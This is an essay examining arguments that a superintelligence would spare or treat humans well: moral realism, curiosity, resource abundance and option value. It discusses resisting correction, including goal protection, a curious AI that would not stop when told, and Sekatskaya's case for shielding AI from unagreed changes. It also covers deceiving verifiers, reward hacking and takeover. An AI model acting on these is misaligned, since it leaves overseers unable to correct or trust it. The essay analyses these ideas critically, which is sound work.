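According to this argument, some acts are wrong, and that is no more up to us than the mass of an electron. A superintelligence would be better than we are at finding out what is true, so it would also be better at finding out what is wrong. Anyone who fully grasps that an act is wrong feels some pull not to do it, and a mind without our fatigue, fear and self-deception would have little to stop it from following that pull. Killing or neglecting people is about as wrong as anything can be, so a superintelligence would treat people well, even if its makers had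 only wanted it to make paperclips.

Critics usually reply that we can easily imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips. Defenders of the argument have a good answer, which is that we can just as easily imagine a brilliant scientist who is wrong only about evolution, but nobody expects a mind that reasons superbly in general to make that one mistake. A machine able to take over the world would also know calculus and that no bachelor is married. It would learn these things by reasoning rather than observation, so it seems odd to assume that it wouldn't also learn that torture is wrong.

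### Are there moral facts, and could a machine find them?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest of its kind, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of those who answered the question about moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned towards it and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, as Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024).

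Some of the best support for moral realism comes from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If acting rationally only meant having consistent wants and serving them well, he would be making no mistake, but most people feel that he is. If they are right, a want can be mistaken even when it is consistent with everything else a person wants, which makes moral facts look less mysterious.

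The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, is sceptical. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who is as certain as any realist that people must not stomp on babies, but who thinks that adding "it is true that" often amounts to thumping the table. People on both sides have strong moral convictions, so such convictions are poor evidence for realism. Still, the claim that there are moral facts deserves real weight, and "morality is just opinion" is too quick a reason to dismiss the whole argument.

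Whether a machine would discover moral truths is less clear. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya, in *Against Coercion* (November 2026), compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial working on the same theorem will all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in that sense, she thinks there is "a decent chance", but not a certainty, that humans and AI will agree about them, because nobody knows how we discover such truths.

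Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whatever they hoped it would show, but ethics has no such procedure. Careful thought can remove contradictions from a moral outlook, but many outlooks may be consistent, and the one a mind reaches could depend on where it started. Defenders reply that reason does more than make our existing beliefs consistent. People have seen through instincts that evolution gave them, such as disgust at harmless things, and a better reasoner should see through more.

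The example of the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays is a problem for the argument it was meant to support. He already knows that the pain will hurt just as much and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label, and he hasn't miscalculated anything. If his preference is a mistake, more intelligence might never correct it. A superintelligence will almost certainly know what humans call wrong, because it needs that knowledge to predict them. But if it cares only about paperclips, working out what really is wrong may be of no use to it.

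### Would knowing make it care?

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think that a person can sincerely make that judgement and have no motivation to act on it. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* lists 41% of philosophers for internalism, 39% for externalism and 12% as undecided. In a like-for-like comparison with 2009, internalism fell from 35% to 30% and externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

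The argument requires both realism and internalism to be true, and fewer philosophers accept both than accept either one. If the two opinions were independent, about 25% (0.62 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would lower the figure. But *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* examined the published answers to the 2009 survey, excluded everyone without a definite opinion, and found that about a third combined realism and internalism with cognitivism, the view that moral judgements state something true or false. Its author inferred that the other 66% accept the orthogonality thesis, then conceded under criticism that the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. One critic remarked that philosophers who answered the question about motivation were probably thinking of humans.

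Internalism is intuitively appealing. If someone said it would be wrong to leave a child to drown but had no inclination to help, most of us would suspect that he didn't mean it. Immanuel Kant went further and held that more rational beings see more clearly what is right and have a stronger motive to do it.

Hume, by contrast, held that knowledge moves us to act only when we also have a relevant desire. Learning that the ice is thin keeps you off the lake only if you want to stay dry. Likewise, learning that an act is wrong stops you only if you want to avoid doing wrong. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral fact and have no desire to act on any of them.

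Even if Hume was wrong, the argument needs more than ordinary internalism, which holds only that moral judgements provide some motivation. A stronger desire can outweigh that motivation, as when someone breaks a promise out of laziness. Many internalists also hold only a conditional version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. The argument requires what Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. The 41% who favour internalism are not thereby committed to all three claims.

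Dung grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument and shows that it still gives no assurance that a superintelligence would be kind. He imagines a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics but is as unmoved by them as the clever psychopath. Strong internalists accept that she could exist, and say only that she doesn't fully mean the word "ought". Their claim is about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what clever minds will do. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine was not sincere.

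A defender could argue that a true superintelligence would surpass us in ethics too, and so must make sincere moral judgements. But this only makes caring part of the definition of superintelligence, and a machine that surpassed us in every field except ethics could still overpower us.

### Could a mind that general fail to question its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon avoid the dispute about internalism. They start from the two premises of the standard argument for danger. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape our control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater.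 The premise about goals holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Today's Go programs play far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they never consider anything outside the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can step back that far would never step back a little further and notice that some things are more important than winning at Go, since the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary".

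Häggström replies that the program could consider every thought on their list without accepting it, and that a more intelligent mind is less likely to accept some claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If winning at Go is the program's only measure of good and bad, it would take "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" to mean that killing all humans would make it win fewer games, which is false. If we instead gave "bad" a meaning that doesn't depend on the program's goal, such as "against the Ten Commandments", the program would agree that killing everyone is bad but carry on anyway, because following the Ten Commandments isn't its goal.

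The same reasoning leads the sand-counting AI to protect its goal and Gandhi to refuse the pill. Suppose that something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether it should care about ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't switched yet, the only standard it has is paperclips. It will therefore keep its goal whenever

E[paperclips | keep the goal] > E[paperclips | switch],

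where E stands for the expected number. If keeping the goal would yield a trillion paperclips and switching would yield a thousand, it keeps the goal. Counting healthy forests would give the opposite answer, but the machine would have to care about forests before it used that count.

As Dung argues, an agent can know that its goal is morally bad, be able to change it, and still have no reason, from its own point of view, to do so. This answers the charge that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, because a mind can have all the generality that Müller and Cannon describe and use it to make paperclips. But this answer assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal.

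The biologist Patrik Lindenfors pressed Häggström on why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable goals of the pure kind, which the Moral Realism Tall Order would rule out. The answer also leaves open which sort of goal real machines will have.

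### When goal protection fails

The comparison above works only if the system has a single, settled goal to use as the standard. Suppose that a system cares partly about finishing its tasks and partly about not hurting anyone, and has never worked out which matters more. A moral argument could then settle which it puts first. Bostrom noticed that humans are often in this position. Häggström thinks our readiness to try out new purposes reflects confusion about what we want, not superior intelligence. Others would call it open-mindedness. Either way, reflection can lead a mind with unsettled goals to better ones, but it can also lead it to drop its concern for others and care only about finishing its tasks.

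Goal protection also favours morality if the agent's final goal is to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Such an agent would use moral discoveries to pursue its goal better. Even Hume could accept this, since the agent already wants to do right. The agent would also resist anyone who tried to make it stop caring about morality. But somebody has to give it that goal, so its kindness would have to be designed in. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names "the objective moral good" as one of the final goals that training a very capable system does not guarantee.

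Bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change its goals, as Bostrom allowed. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's code. It offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximiser agrees because doing so leaves more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses further cases of agents with reasons to change their own goals. In a bargain like Häggström's, though, the new goal is whatever the other party wants, so people benefit only if that party is on their side.

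Learning itself might also rule out stupid goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence and values evolved together. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is full of values from the beginning. This is a fair objection to picturing a mind as a neutral calculator with a goal plugged in. But those values serve the animal that has them, and they don't stop a fox from killing hens.

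Dung reports the philosopher Peter Railton's more specific suggestion that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations have a common root. If so, developers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to respond to evidence. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, a machine would have moral sensitivity by default, but this supports the motivation premise only if that sensitivity includes caring about moral considerations as well as noticing them.

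Dung sees some evidence on the other side in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to do whatever earns the most reward. Developers can make a system excellent at earning nearly any reward they choose, even a silly one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a program trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle past the same three targets because this scored more points than finishing the course, and it kept circling while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. A game is much simpler than the world, though, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's abilities from just any reward.

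### Would moral truth be good for us?

Even if a superintelligence discovered what is right and acted on it, people would be safe only if what is right includes their survival and well-being. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, examines what a powerful AI would do if it adopted each of several leading moral theories.

Utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the total pleasure of all beings that can feel. A utilitarian AI would want us to be happy, but it might also notice that we use a lot of space and energy. Suppose, for illustration, that a digital mind is as happy as a human and needs a hundredth of the resources. The resources that now support eight billion people could then support 800 billion digital minds, and the AI would count replacing us as an enormous improvement.

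A Kantian AI would treat every reasoning being as an end and never merely as a means, so it would not lie to us or kill us. But it need not care much about our wellbeing, and we could have poor lives in a world that AIs increasingly design for themselves. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that we choose the rules of society without knowing what place we will have in it, and thought we would then protect the worst-off. An AI that followed such rules would treat us well if it counted us as members of society. But Hendrycks points out that humans who try this thought experiment rarely consider that they might turn out to be cows, and an AI might leave us out in the same way.

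Animals raise a similar problem even if no digital minds exist. An AI that gave a pig's suffering the same weight as ours might close livestock farms. It might also return much of the land to wild animals if it thought their lives were worth more in total than the human uses of that land. The PhilPapers survey found that 51% of philosophers who answered favour an environmental ethics that isn't centred on humans, while 42% favour one that is. It also found that 39% think some future AI systems will be conscious and 27% think none will.

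There are also good reasons to accept the people premise. Nearly every moral tradition condemns killing the innocent, and many philosophers treat the utilitarian's willingness to replace us as a reason to doubt utilitarianism. In the same survey, 56% said one should not push a man off a footbridge to save five others, and 22% said one should. If the moral facts resemble what most philosophers believe, a superintelligence that obeyed them probably wouldn't kill us. It is less certain to help us flourish, and philosophers are split almost equally among the main families of moral theory.

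A superintelligence that obeyed moral truth might still be disastrous for humans. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. That would include human brains, which yield far less. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and leave about a hundred billion other galaxies to hedonium. This would sacrifice only a tiny share of the possible pleasure, but a machine that obeyed the moral truth would have no reason to sacrifice any, so people would have to build the exception in.

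Müller and Cannon also allow that human extinction could be the ethically best outcome, though extinction might not involve harming anyone. Some defenders of the argument say that if killing us would be best, we shouldn't object. Their position may be consistent, but they have given up the claim that a superintelligence will treat people well.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) predicts that the ethics of a superintelligent AI will differ from ours "by definition", and may even become incomprehensible to us. The definition of superintelligence doesn't imply this, nor does it imply the altruism Gawdat attributes to such an AI. But if an AI's ethics did diverge from ours in this way, we would have trouble telling a moral discovery from a malfunction.

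### How much should the argument reassure anyone?

One writer defending the argument online gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true. If realism is false, the writer sees a 50% chance that nothing matters, in which case it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. That leaves a 7.5% chance (0.15 × 0.5) that realism is false and something still matters, so the writer concludes that realism has a 92.5% chance of being true.

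That last step is a mistake. The 92.5% is the chance that either realism is true or nothing matters, while the chance that realism is true is still 85%. Only the 85% is relevant to predicting what a machine will do, because a machine can't discover moral facts that don't exist, even if it is sensible for us to bet on them.

The writer also gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true. The case against it depends on realism, so if realism is true, the remaining steps must together have a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.59. For example, the writer could be 77% sure that the machine would find the moral facts and 77% sure that they would then govern what it does. Philosophers are evenly split on whether moral judgements motivate at all, so the second figure looks high. Lowering it to 40% would reduce the probability that all the steps hold from 50% to about 26%.

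The writer then says that someone who was 99% sure that AI would kill everyone should come down to about 50%. The multiplication is right (0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495), but it assumes that we survive whenever the machine obeys the moral truth. If there is a 30% chance that replacing us is morally right, the risk is 0.495 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 65%. The writer's own estimate of the danger is only about 8%, so most of that optimism must have other sources.

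The writer has in mind a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. A machine only somewhat smarter than us might do irreversible harm long before it made as much progress in ethics as the writer imagines.

### Agreement without moral facts

Someone who rejects moral realism can still expect reflection to lead different minds to similar values. People who think hard about ethics often reach views that their earlier selves would have accepted if they had heard the reasons. If that holds for minds in general, many of them might reach roughly the same values, and those might be the values we would reach ourselves.

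The evidence for this comes from humans, who are a narrow sample because they share an evolutionary history, a need for company and a long habit of copying one another. Agreement on rules is also easier to explain than agreement on goals. A society of machines that wanted to make paperclips and one that wanted to make staples would probably both forbid theft among their members, because theft would slow production, but they would still disagree about what to do with the world's steel.

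Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a mind's goals as a point that moves as the mind reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, it always comes to rest in the same place. There may also be several resting places, and where the point starts would determine which one it reaches, just as rain on a mountain range runs into different lakes depending on the slope it lands on. In that case, developers would not have to get a machine's values exactly right, but they would have to start it with values that lead to a good resting place.

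Sekatskaya calls it "natural alignment" when an AI comes to share our values without being forced to. She thinks this could happen not only through moral realism but also through convergent evolution, the process that gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies although they are not closely related. In her view, certain norms, such as a rule against killing members of one's own group, may suit any intelligent social being that has to cooperate to survive.

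That example also shows the limits of the idea, because humans have had such rules for as long as anyone knows and have still killed many outsiders. Sekatskaya says the mechanism works only while cooperation remains mutually beneficial. She then asks why a superintelligence that could rewrite itself wouldn't delete its moral sense as soon as it no longer needed us. Her answer resembles the story of Gandhi and the pill. We care about babies now, so we would refuse a "Psychopathy Pill" that stopped us caring about them, even for a reward.

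This is goal protection again, but here it benefits people. It is a good reason to expect a machine that truly cares about people to go on caring, but it doesn't explain how the machine came to care. Sekatskaya says the moral sense must be part of the AI's identity, not a rule it follows under threat. Sekatskaya adds that the AI must be free to develop its own character and that the law must protect it from changes it hasn't agreed to. Under those conditions, if the AI's concern for people turned out to be shallow, nobody would have the right to correct it.

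## Would it value human diversity, beauty and curiosity?

A superintelligence might care nothing about right and wrong and still want people around because it found them interesting. Arguments of this kind assume it would have a taste for knowledge, variety or beauty, rather than a moral sense. They avoid the dispute about whether moral judgements motivate, because a mind that finds something fascinating already wants more of it. They depend mainly on the people premise, which is that living humans who fare well are what would satisfy that taste.

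The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that "artificial curiosity" would make AIs very interested in humans. Elon Musk made a similar argument in July 2023, soon after he founded the AI company xAI. He said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and Fortune (2023) reported that he considered humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

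Others make a similar argument about art. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, gives the usual wording: the AI will probably have aesthetic preferences, "And humans make art!", so it will want to keep us. Kornetzke extends the idea to other species by describing the biosphere as an irreplaceable library.

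### What a curious machine would want

Schmidhuber has a precise theory of curiosity. A learning program keeps a record of what it has observed and looks for patterns that let it store the record in fewer bits. Its reward is the saving:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

If the program finds a new pattern that shortens a record of the tides from 1,000 bits to 900, it gets a reward of 100. It gets no reward from random static, which contains no pattern to find, or from a blank wall, which it can already describe in a few bits. Human behaviour falls somewhere between the two, since it is full of regularities that take a long time to work out. People also find regularities themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Schmidhuber expected an AI that loved simplicity to end up loving humans, because we are such good simplifiers.

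But this reward comes only from improvement, so it stops when there is nothing left to learn. A child who has mastered noughts and crosses gets bored with it for the same reason. A superintelligence that had learned all it could about people would get no further reward from them, though learning it all might take a long time if people kept changing.

Schmidhuber also argued, in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that we needn't be afraid because "most beings are mostly interested in those who are similar to themselves". By that reasoning, AIs would seem to be more interested in other machines than in people. According to a summary of a podcast interview on VoiceRank, he expects superintelligent AI scientists to be fascinated by their origins and to protect life, but to take more interest in one another and in spreading through space. Their lack of interest would not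 keep us safe, since road builders have no interest in beetles and still pave over them.

Musk planned to build curiosity into xAI's systems and expected kindness to follow. He preferred this to programming in morality, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander sympathised with that motive but pointed out that Musk would still be deciding what the AI should want. Musk would also lose the power to change his mind, because an AI devoted to curiosity, unlike one that follows orders, might not stop when he told it to.

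Musk still held the view in 2026, with qualifications. SpaceX absorbed xAI, and its IPO filing listed understanding "the true nature of the universe" among the company's aims, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. Early in the year, Patel questioned him about the plan in *Elon Musk*. Musk did not expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, and he said of his hopes for Grok, xAI's model, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." In July, he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". In an October interview, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) published in Chinese translation, he expected a superintelligence to treat us much as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

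In December, Musk said on a podcast from the magazine *Tablet* that the chance of superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity is not zero, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), a Chinese report on the episode. He also suggested that aliens may never have visited us because they think we are too primitive to be worth contacting, like people in a boat who pass an island of chimpanzees and sail on. If advanced aliens might react to us that way, a superintelligence might too.

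### Seeking the truth and telling it

Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so a mind can be rigorous about physics without having good values. Musk replied that people trapped in a bad system can do good science without believing in the system. That is true of some of those physicists, but it doesn't show that good science leads to good aims.

Patel also worried that training could reward a system for deceiving the people who check its work. Musk answered that reality is the best verifier, because a badly designed rocket blows up. But a successful launch doesn't show that the AI told its engineers everything about the rocket. Deception can depend on accurate beliefs, as when a card cheat secretly knows which cards the other players hold.

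Musk's concern about forcing an AI to lie is better founded. He cites HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning what it was. HAL concluded that it should deliver them dead. The example is a sensible warning against giving a powerful system contradictory orders, but it gives no reason to think that a system with consistent orders would care about astronauts.

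Curiosity may also be only an instrumental goal. The blog post *maximal curiousity is not useful* responds to a friend of its author who thought a "maximally curious" superintelligence from xAI would remove the danger. It points out that people mostly want truths because truths help them make useful predictions. A superintelligence that wanted truths for the same reason would study people only as long as they might affect its plans. It might not need to feel curious even to do that. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such an AI to chess programs, which win without feeling dedicated.

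Developers who wanted to make curiosity a final goal could easily get something else. Alexander imagines them rewarding an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in the Guatemalan jungle, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test. But it may have learned to want knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty.

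### Symmetry and chickens

Yudkowsky and Soares test these arguments by imagining a superintelligence that loves symmetry, which sounds less noble than loving truth or beauty. Such a machine might not cherish us for having two matching halves and making many car wheels, because it could rearrange our atoms, and those of our factories, into things far more symmetrical than a person or a wheel.

They then grant that the machine's idea of symmetry might be so peculiar that it ranks humans very highly. Even so, living people would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the machine could clone the best specimen or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them move about freely if it could store more of them in less space.

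Farmers have done much the same to chickens. There are plenty of hens because nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs, but many live in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to keep them. Breeders have also changed the birds, and some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Some farms have improved because people who care about the hens themselves put pressure on farmers, which wanting eggs would never have led anyone to do. Even the hens' existence depends on the lack of an alternative, just as there would be far fewer cows if the companies trying to make beef without them succeeded.

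The Economist interviewer reminded Musk that he had once said we would be pet Labradors at best, and he replied that Labradors are pretty happy. Many are, but breeders chose their temperament, and owners decide what they eat, whether they have puppies and when a vet puts them down. Labradors also do well because their owners are fond of them, which is different from finding them interesting.

The symmetry example shows that a superintelligence could value a quality humans have without valuing humans, but it is less reliable as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is "no real chance" that a symmetry-loving superintelligence would keep us healthy, happy and free. This assumes that it wants as much symmetry as it can get and has no other taste that would favour us. A mind with many tastes, each of which it could largely satisfy, might behave differently.

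### Dividing the resources

The outcome depends on how much the AI values more of something it already has. Suppose that minds it designs for itself yield 50 units of interest per unit of resource, and humans yield 1. It has R units of resource and gives h of them to humans. If its value is linear, so that the millionth unit of interest is worth as much as the first, the total is

V = 50(R − h) + h.

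Each unit of resources that goes to humans yields 1 unit of value but would yield 50 elsewhere, so the AI gives them nothing. It would still give them nothing if they yielded 49.

Most human tastes are not linear. A museum's hundredth painting of sunflowers adds less to the collection than its first. Weighted logarithms are a simple way to represent such diminishing returns:

V = 50 ln(R − h) + ln h.

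The AI does best when the last unit given to humans adds as much value as the last unit used elsewhere, which means 50/(R − h) = 1/h. This gives h = R/51, so humans get about 2%.

The human share could be ample. Musk told Patel that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. If R were the Sun's total output, the human share would be nearly 40 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

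Musk made roughly this argument when Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people. He said it would want "not just scale, but also scope". He argued that eliminating humanity would free resources for only a few more identical robots and would destroy the information associated with us.

However, the logarithm overstates what humans would get. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula treats a world without humans as infinitely bad, which assumes what the argument was meant to show. Using 50 ln(1 + R − h) + ln(1 + h) avoids this. Humans then get (R − 49)/51 if R is above 49, and nothing otherwise. With 100 units in total they get 1, and their share approaches 2% as the AI's resources grow. An AI might therefore get rid of us before it had enough resources to find us worth keeping.

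Both formulas also give humans a separate term. If the AI instead values interesting minds in general, the value is ln(50(R − h) + h), and the human share is again zero because designed minds add more to the same total. Diminishing returns therefore help us only if the AI values humans as a separate kind of thing.

Our share would also depend on how many other kinds of things the AI valued. Patel suggested that it might make a million varieties of robot and keep humans as well. If it valued each variety as much as it valued humans, we would get about a millionth of the resources. A millionth of the Sun's output is still 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but an inventive AI could think of trillions of kinds, which would leave us with far less sunlight than Earth gets now.

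People sometimes value things for their origin. Collectors pay far more for an original painting than for a copy that looks the same, and an AI could also value human things because they are human. But this would not guarantee kindness, since a collector can treasure Van Gogh's paintings without caring whether Van Gogh had enough to eat.

### Records, samples and living people

Even if the AI sets aside 2% of its resources for humans, it still has to decide how to use them. If a free person uses 1 unit of resource and yields 1 unit of interest, while a detailed record of a person uses 0.001 and yields 0.2, then records yield 200 times as much interest per unit of resource, and the AI would use the human share for records. Yudkowsky and Soares mention brains preserved in amber and a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence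 would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run mostly crude simulations.

A superintelligence could value human diversity and still keep very few people. If one person in a thousand has some trait, a random sample of 10,000 people has a more than 99.99% chance of including it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Keeping that many people would mean keeping about one in 800,000, yet almost no trait that common would be lost. Seed banks similarly preserve varieties of wheat without protecting any particular field.

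Valuing people because they are interesting also means valuing some more than others. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Musk said on the *Tablet* podcast that a "lot of people seem like NPCs", the scripted background characters in video games, though he called them "definitely human". A superintelligence might think the same of nearly everyone. A good doctor, by contrast, treats even the patients she finds dull, because she cares about their health.

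Defenders can reply that some facts about people can be observed only when people are free. Biologists study chimpanzees in the wild because caged ones behave differently. If an AI wanted to see where humanity goes next, as Musk hopes Grok will, farming us would change the behavior it wanted to observe. The comparison with chickens is weakest here, because hens still lay the eggs farmers want when they are caged.

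But this sort of freedom doesn't ensure a good life. A biologist who wants to observe natural behaviour usually leaves the chimpanzees to their diseases and fights. Musk points out that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees, but many who support those reserves care about the animals as well as the research. Alexander adds that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies, and that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

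### Irreplaceable information

A more cautious argument doesn't require the AI to have any particular taste. Destroying a living civilisation would also destroy information that nobody could recover, so an agent that might need that information later has a reason to wait. Even a paperclip maximiser could have this reason if it thought studying people might help it predict another civilisation it met in space.

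Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In an invented case, using up Earth now is worth 10 to the AI. If it waits, there is a 10% chance it will discover that living humanity is worth 200 to it. Otherwise it uses Earth later, when doing so is worth only 9. Waiting is worth

0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 9 = 28.1,

so it waits. Because delay costs so little in this example, it would wait even if the chance of such a discovery were only 1%.

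The AI might instead be able to scan everyone, giving up 1 unit of value to do so, then use up Earth now and consult the scans later. If the scans keep a fraction f of what living humanity would have been worth, this plan is worth 9 + 20f, which beats waiting only when f is above about 0.955. An AI that doubted its copies would be that good would therefore have good reason to leave living people alone.

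Musk makes a similar case for keeping humans. According to 凤凰网, he regards humans as civilisation's safety net, because they have proved reliable in Earth's conditions and digital superintelligence has not. A superintelligence unsure of its own design might keep humans for the same reason.

These reasons are strongest at first, when the AI knows least about us and itself. As it learns, large surprises become less likely, its copies improve and its machines build a record of reliability. If its interest in us halved every ten years, our weight in the logarithmic formula would fall from 1 to less than 0.001 in a century, and our share from 2% to about 0.002%. Alexander recalls that scientists have sometimes made colonies of extremely happy rats, learned what happened and gone back to less pleasant experiments. Musk himself thinks that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will end it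 when it gets boring. New generations of people might keep surprising the AI for a very long time, but their safety would depend on continuing to do so.

Option value also protects only what is needed to keep the option open. Two laboratories still hold samples of the smallpox virus, partly because researchers may need them, but nobody wants the virus to flourish. An AI with the same attitude to people might preserve enough of us to restart a civilisation without caring whether anyone was happy.

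In the *Tablet* interview, Musk suggested that AI should instead aim to maximise humanity's total freedom of action. Unlike truth or curiosity, this goal is about people, so it comes closer to satisfying the people premise. But developers would have to succeed in giving the AI that goal. They would also have to define it carefully, because humanity's total freedom could rise while some people lost all of theirs.

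## Would it spare us because that is cheap or useful?

A superintelligence that found people neither precious nor interesting might still have no reason to harm them. Some people argue this on the grounds that space is vast, that the superintelligence could leave, that it could get its way without violence, or that it would gain more by trading with us. These arguments don't assume that it is good, and they don't depend on the motivation premise. They work only if our living well is, and remains, the outcome that takes the fewest resources or benefits the superintelligence most.

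Kornetzke makes most of these arguments in his essay of September 2026. He asks readers to assume the worst case, in which a superintelligence escapes control, has goals incompatible with ours and regards us as a threat. He argues that even then it wouldn't necessarily exterminate us, because it could negotiate with us, deter us, manipulate us, or make itself indispensable or impossible to control. New physics might also give it somewhere else to go. He thinks anyone who imagines it inventing ways to defeat every government should also consider that it could invent ways to avoid the conflict.

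He is right that extermination doesn't follow. But having more options doesn't make the gentle ones more likely, since a superintelligence would choose whichever served its goals best, and new discoveries could make harsh options easier too. Some peaceful options are also bad for us. For example, people could stay alive but no longer decide much, because a machine manipulates them and they can't switch it off.

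Kornetzke mainly answers the fear that a superintelligence would attack us because we threatened it. Many researchers worry more that it would wreck our habitat while building something.

### Half a billionth of the sunlight

According to the argument from abundance, Earth is too small to be worth taking. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is our distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks a disc of area πr². Our share is therefore

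πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

With r = 6,370 km and d = 150 million km, this fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under half a billionth. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth would lose about a seventieth of a second of sunlight each year.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, agrees that Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but denies that a superintelligence would therefore leave us that sunlight. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you that, but he won't, because he has no interest in what it would achieve.

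Let c be the fraction of its resources that the AI loses by sparing us, and let b be the largest fraction it would give up for our survival. It spares us if b is greater than c. The size of the solar system makes c very small but doesn't change b, and if b is zero, the AI won't spare us however small c is, unless c is also zero. If b isn't zero, the size of the solar system hardly matters, because our bodies need so little even of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of that sunlight.

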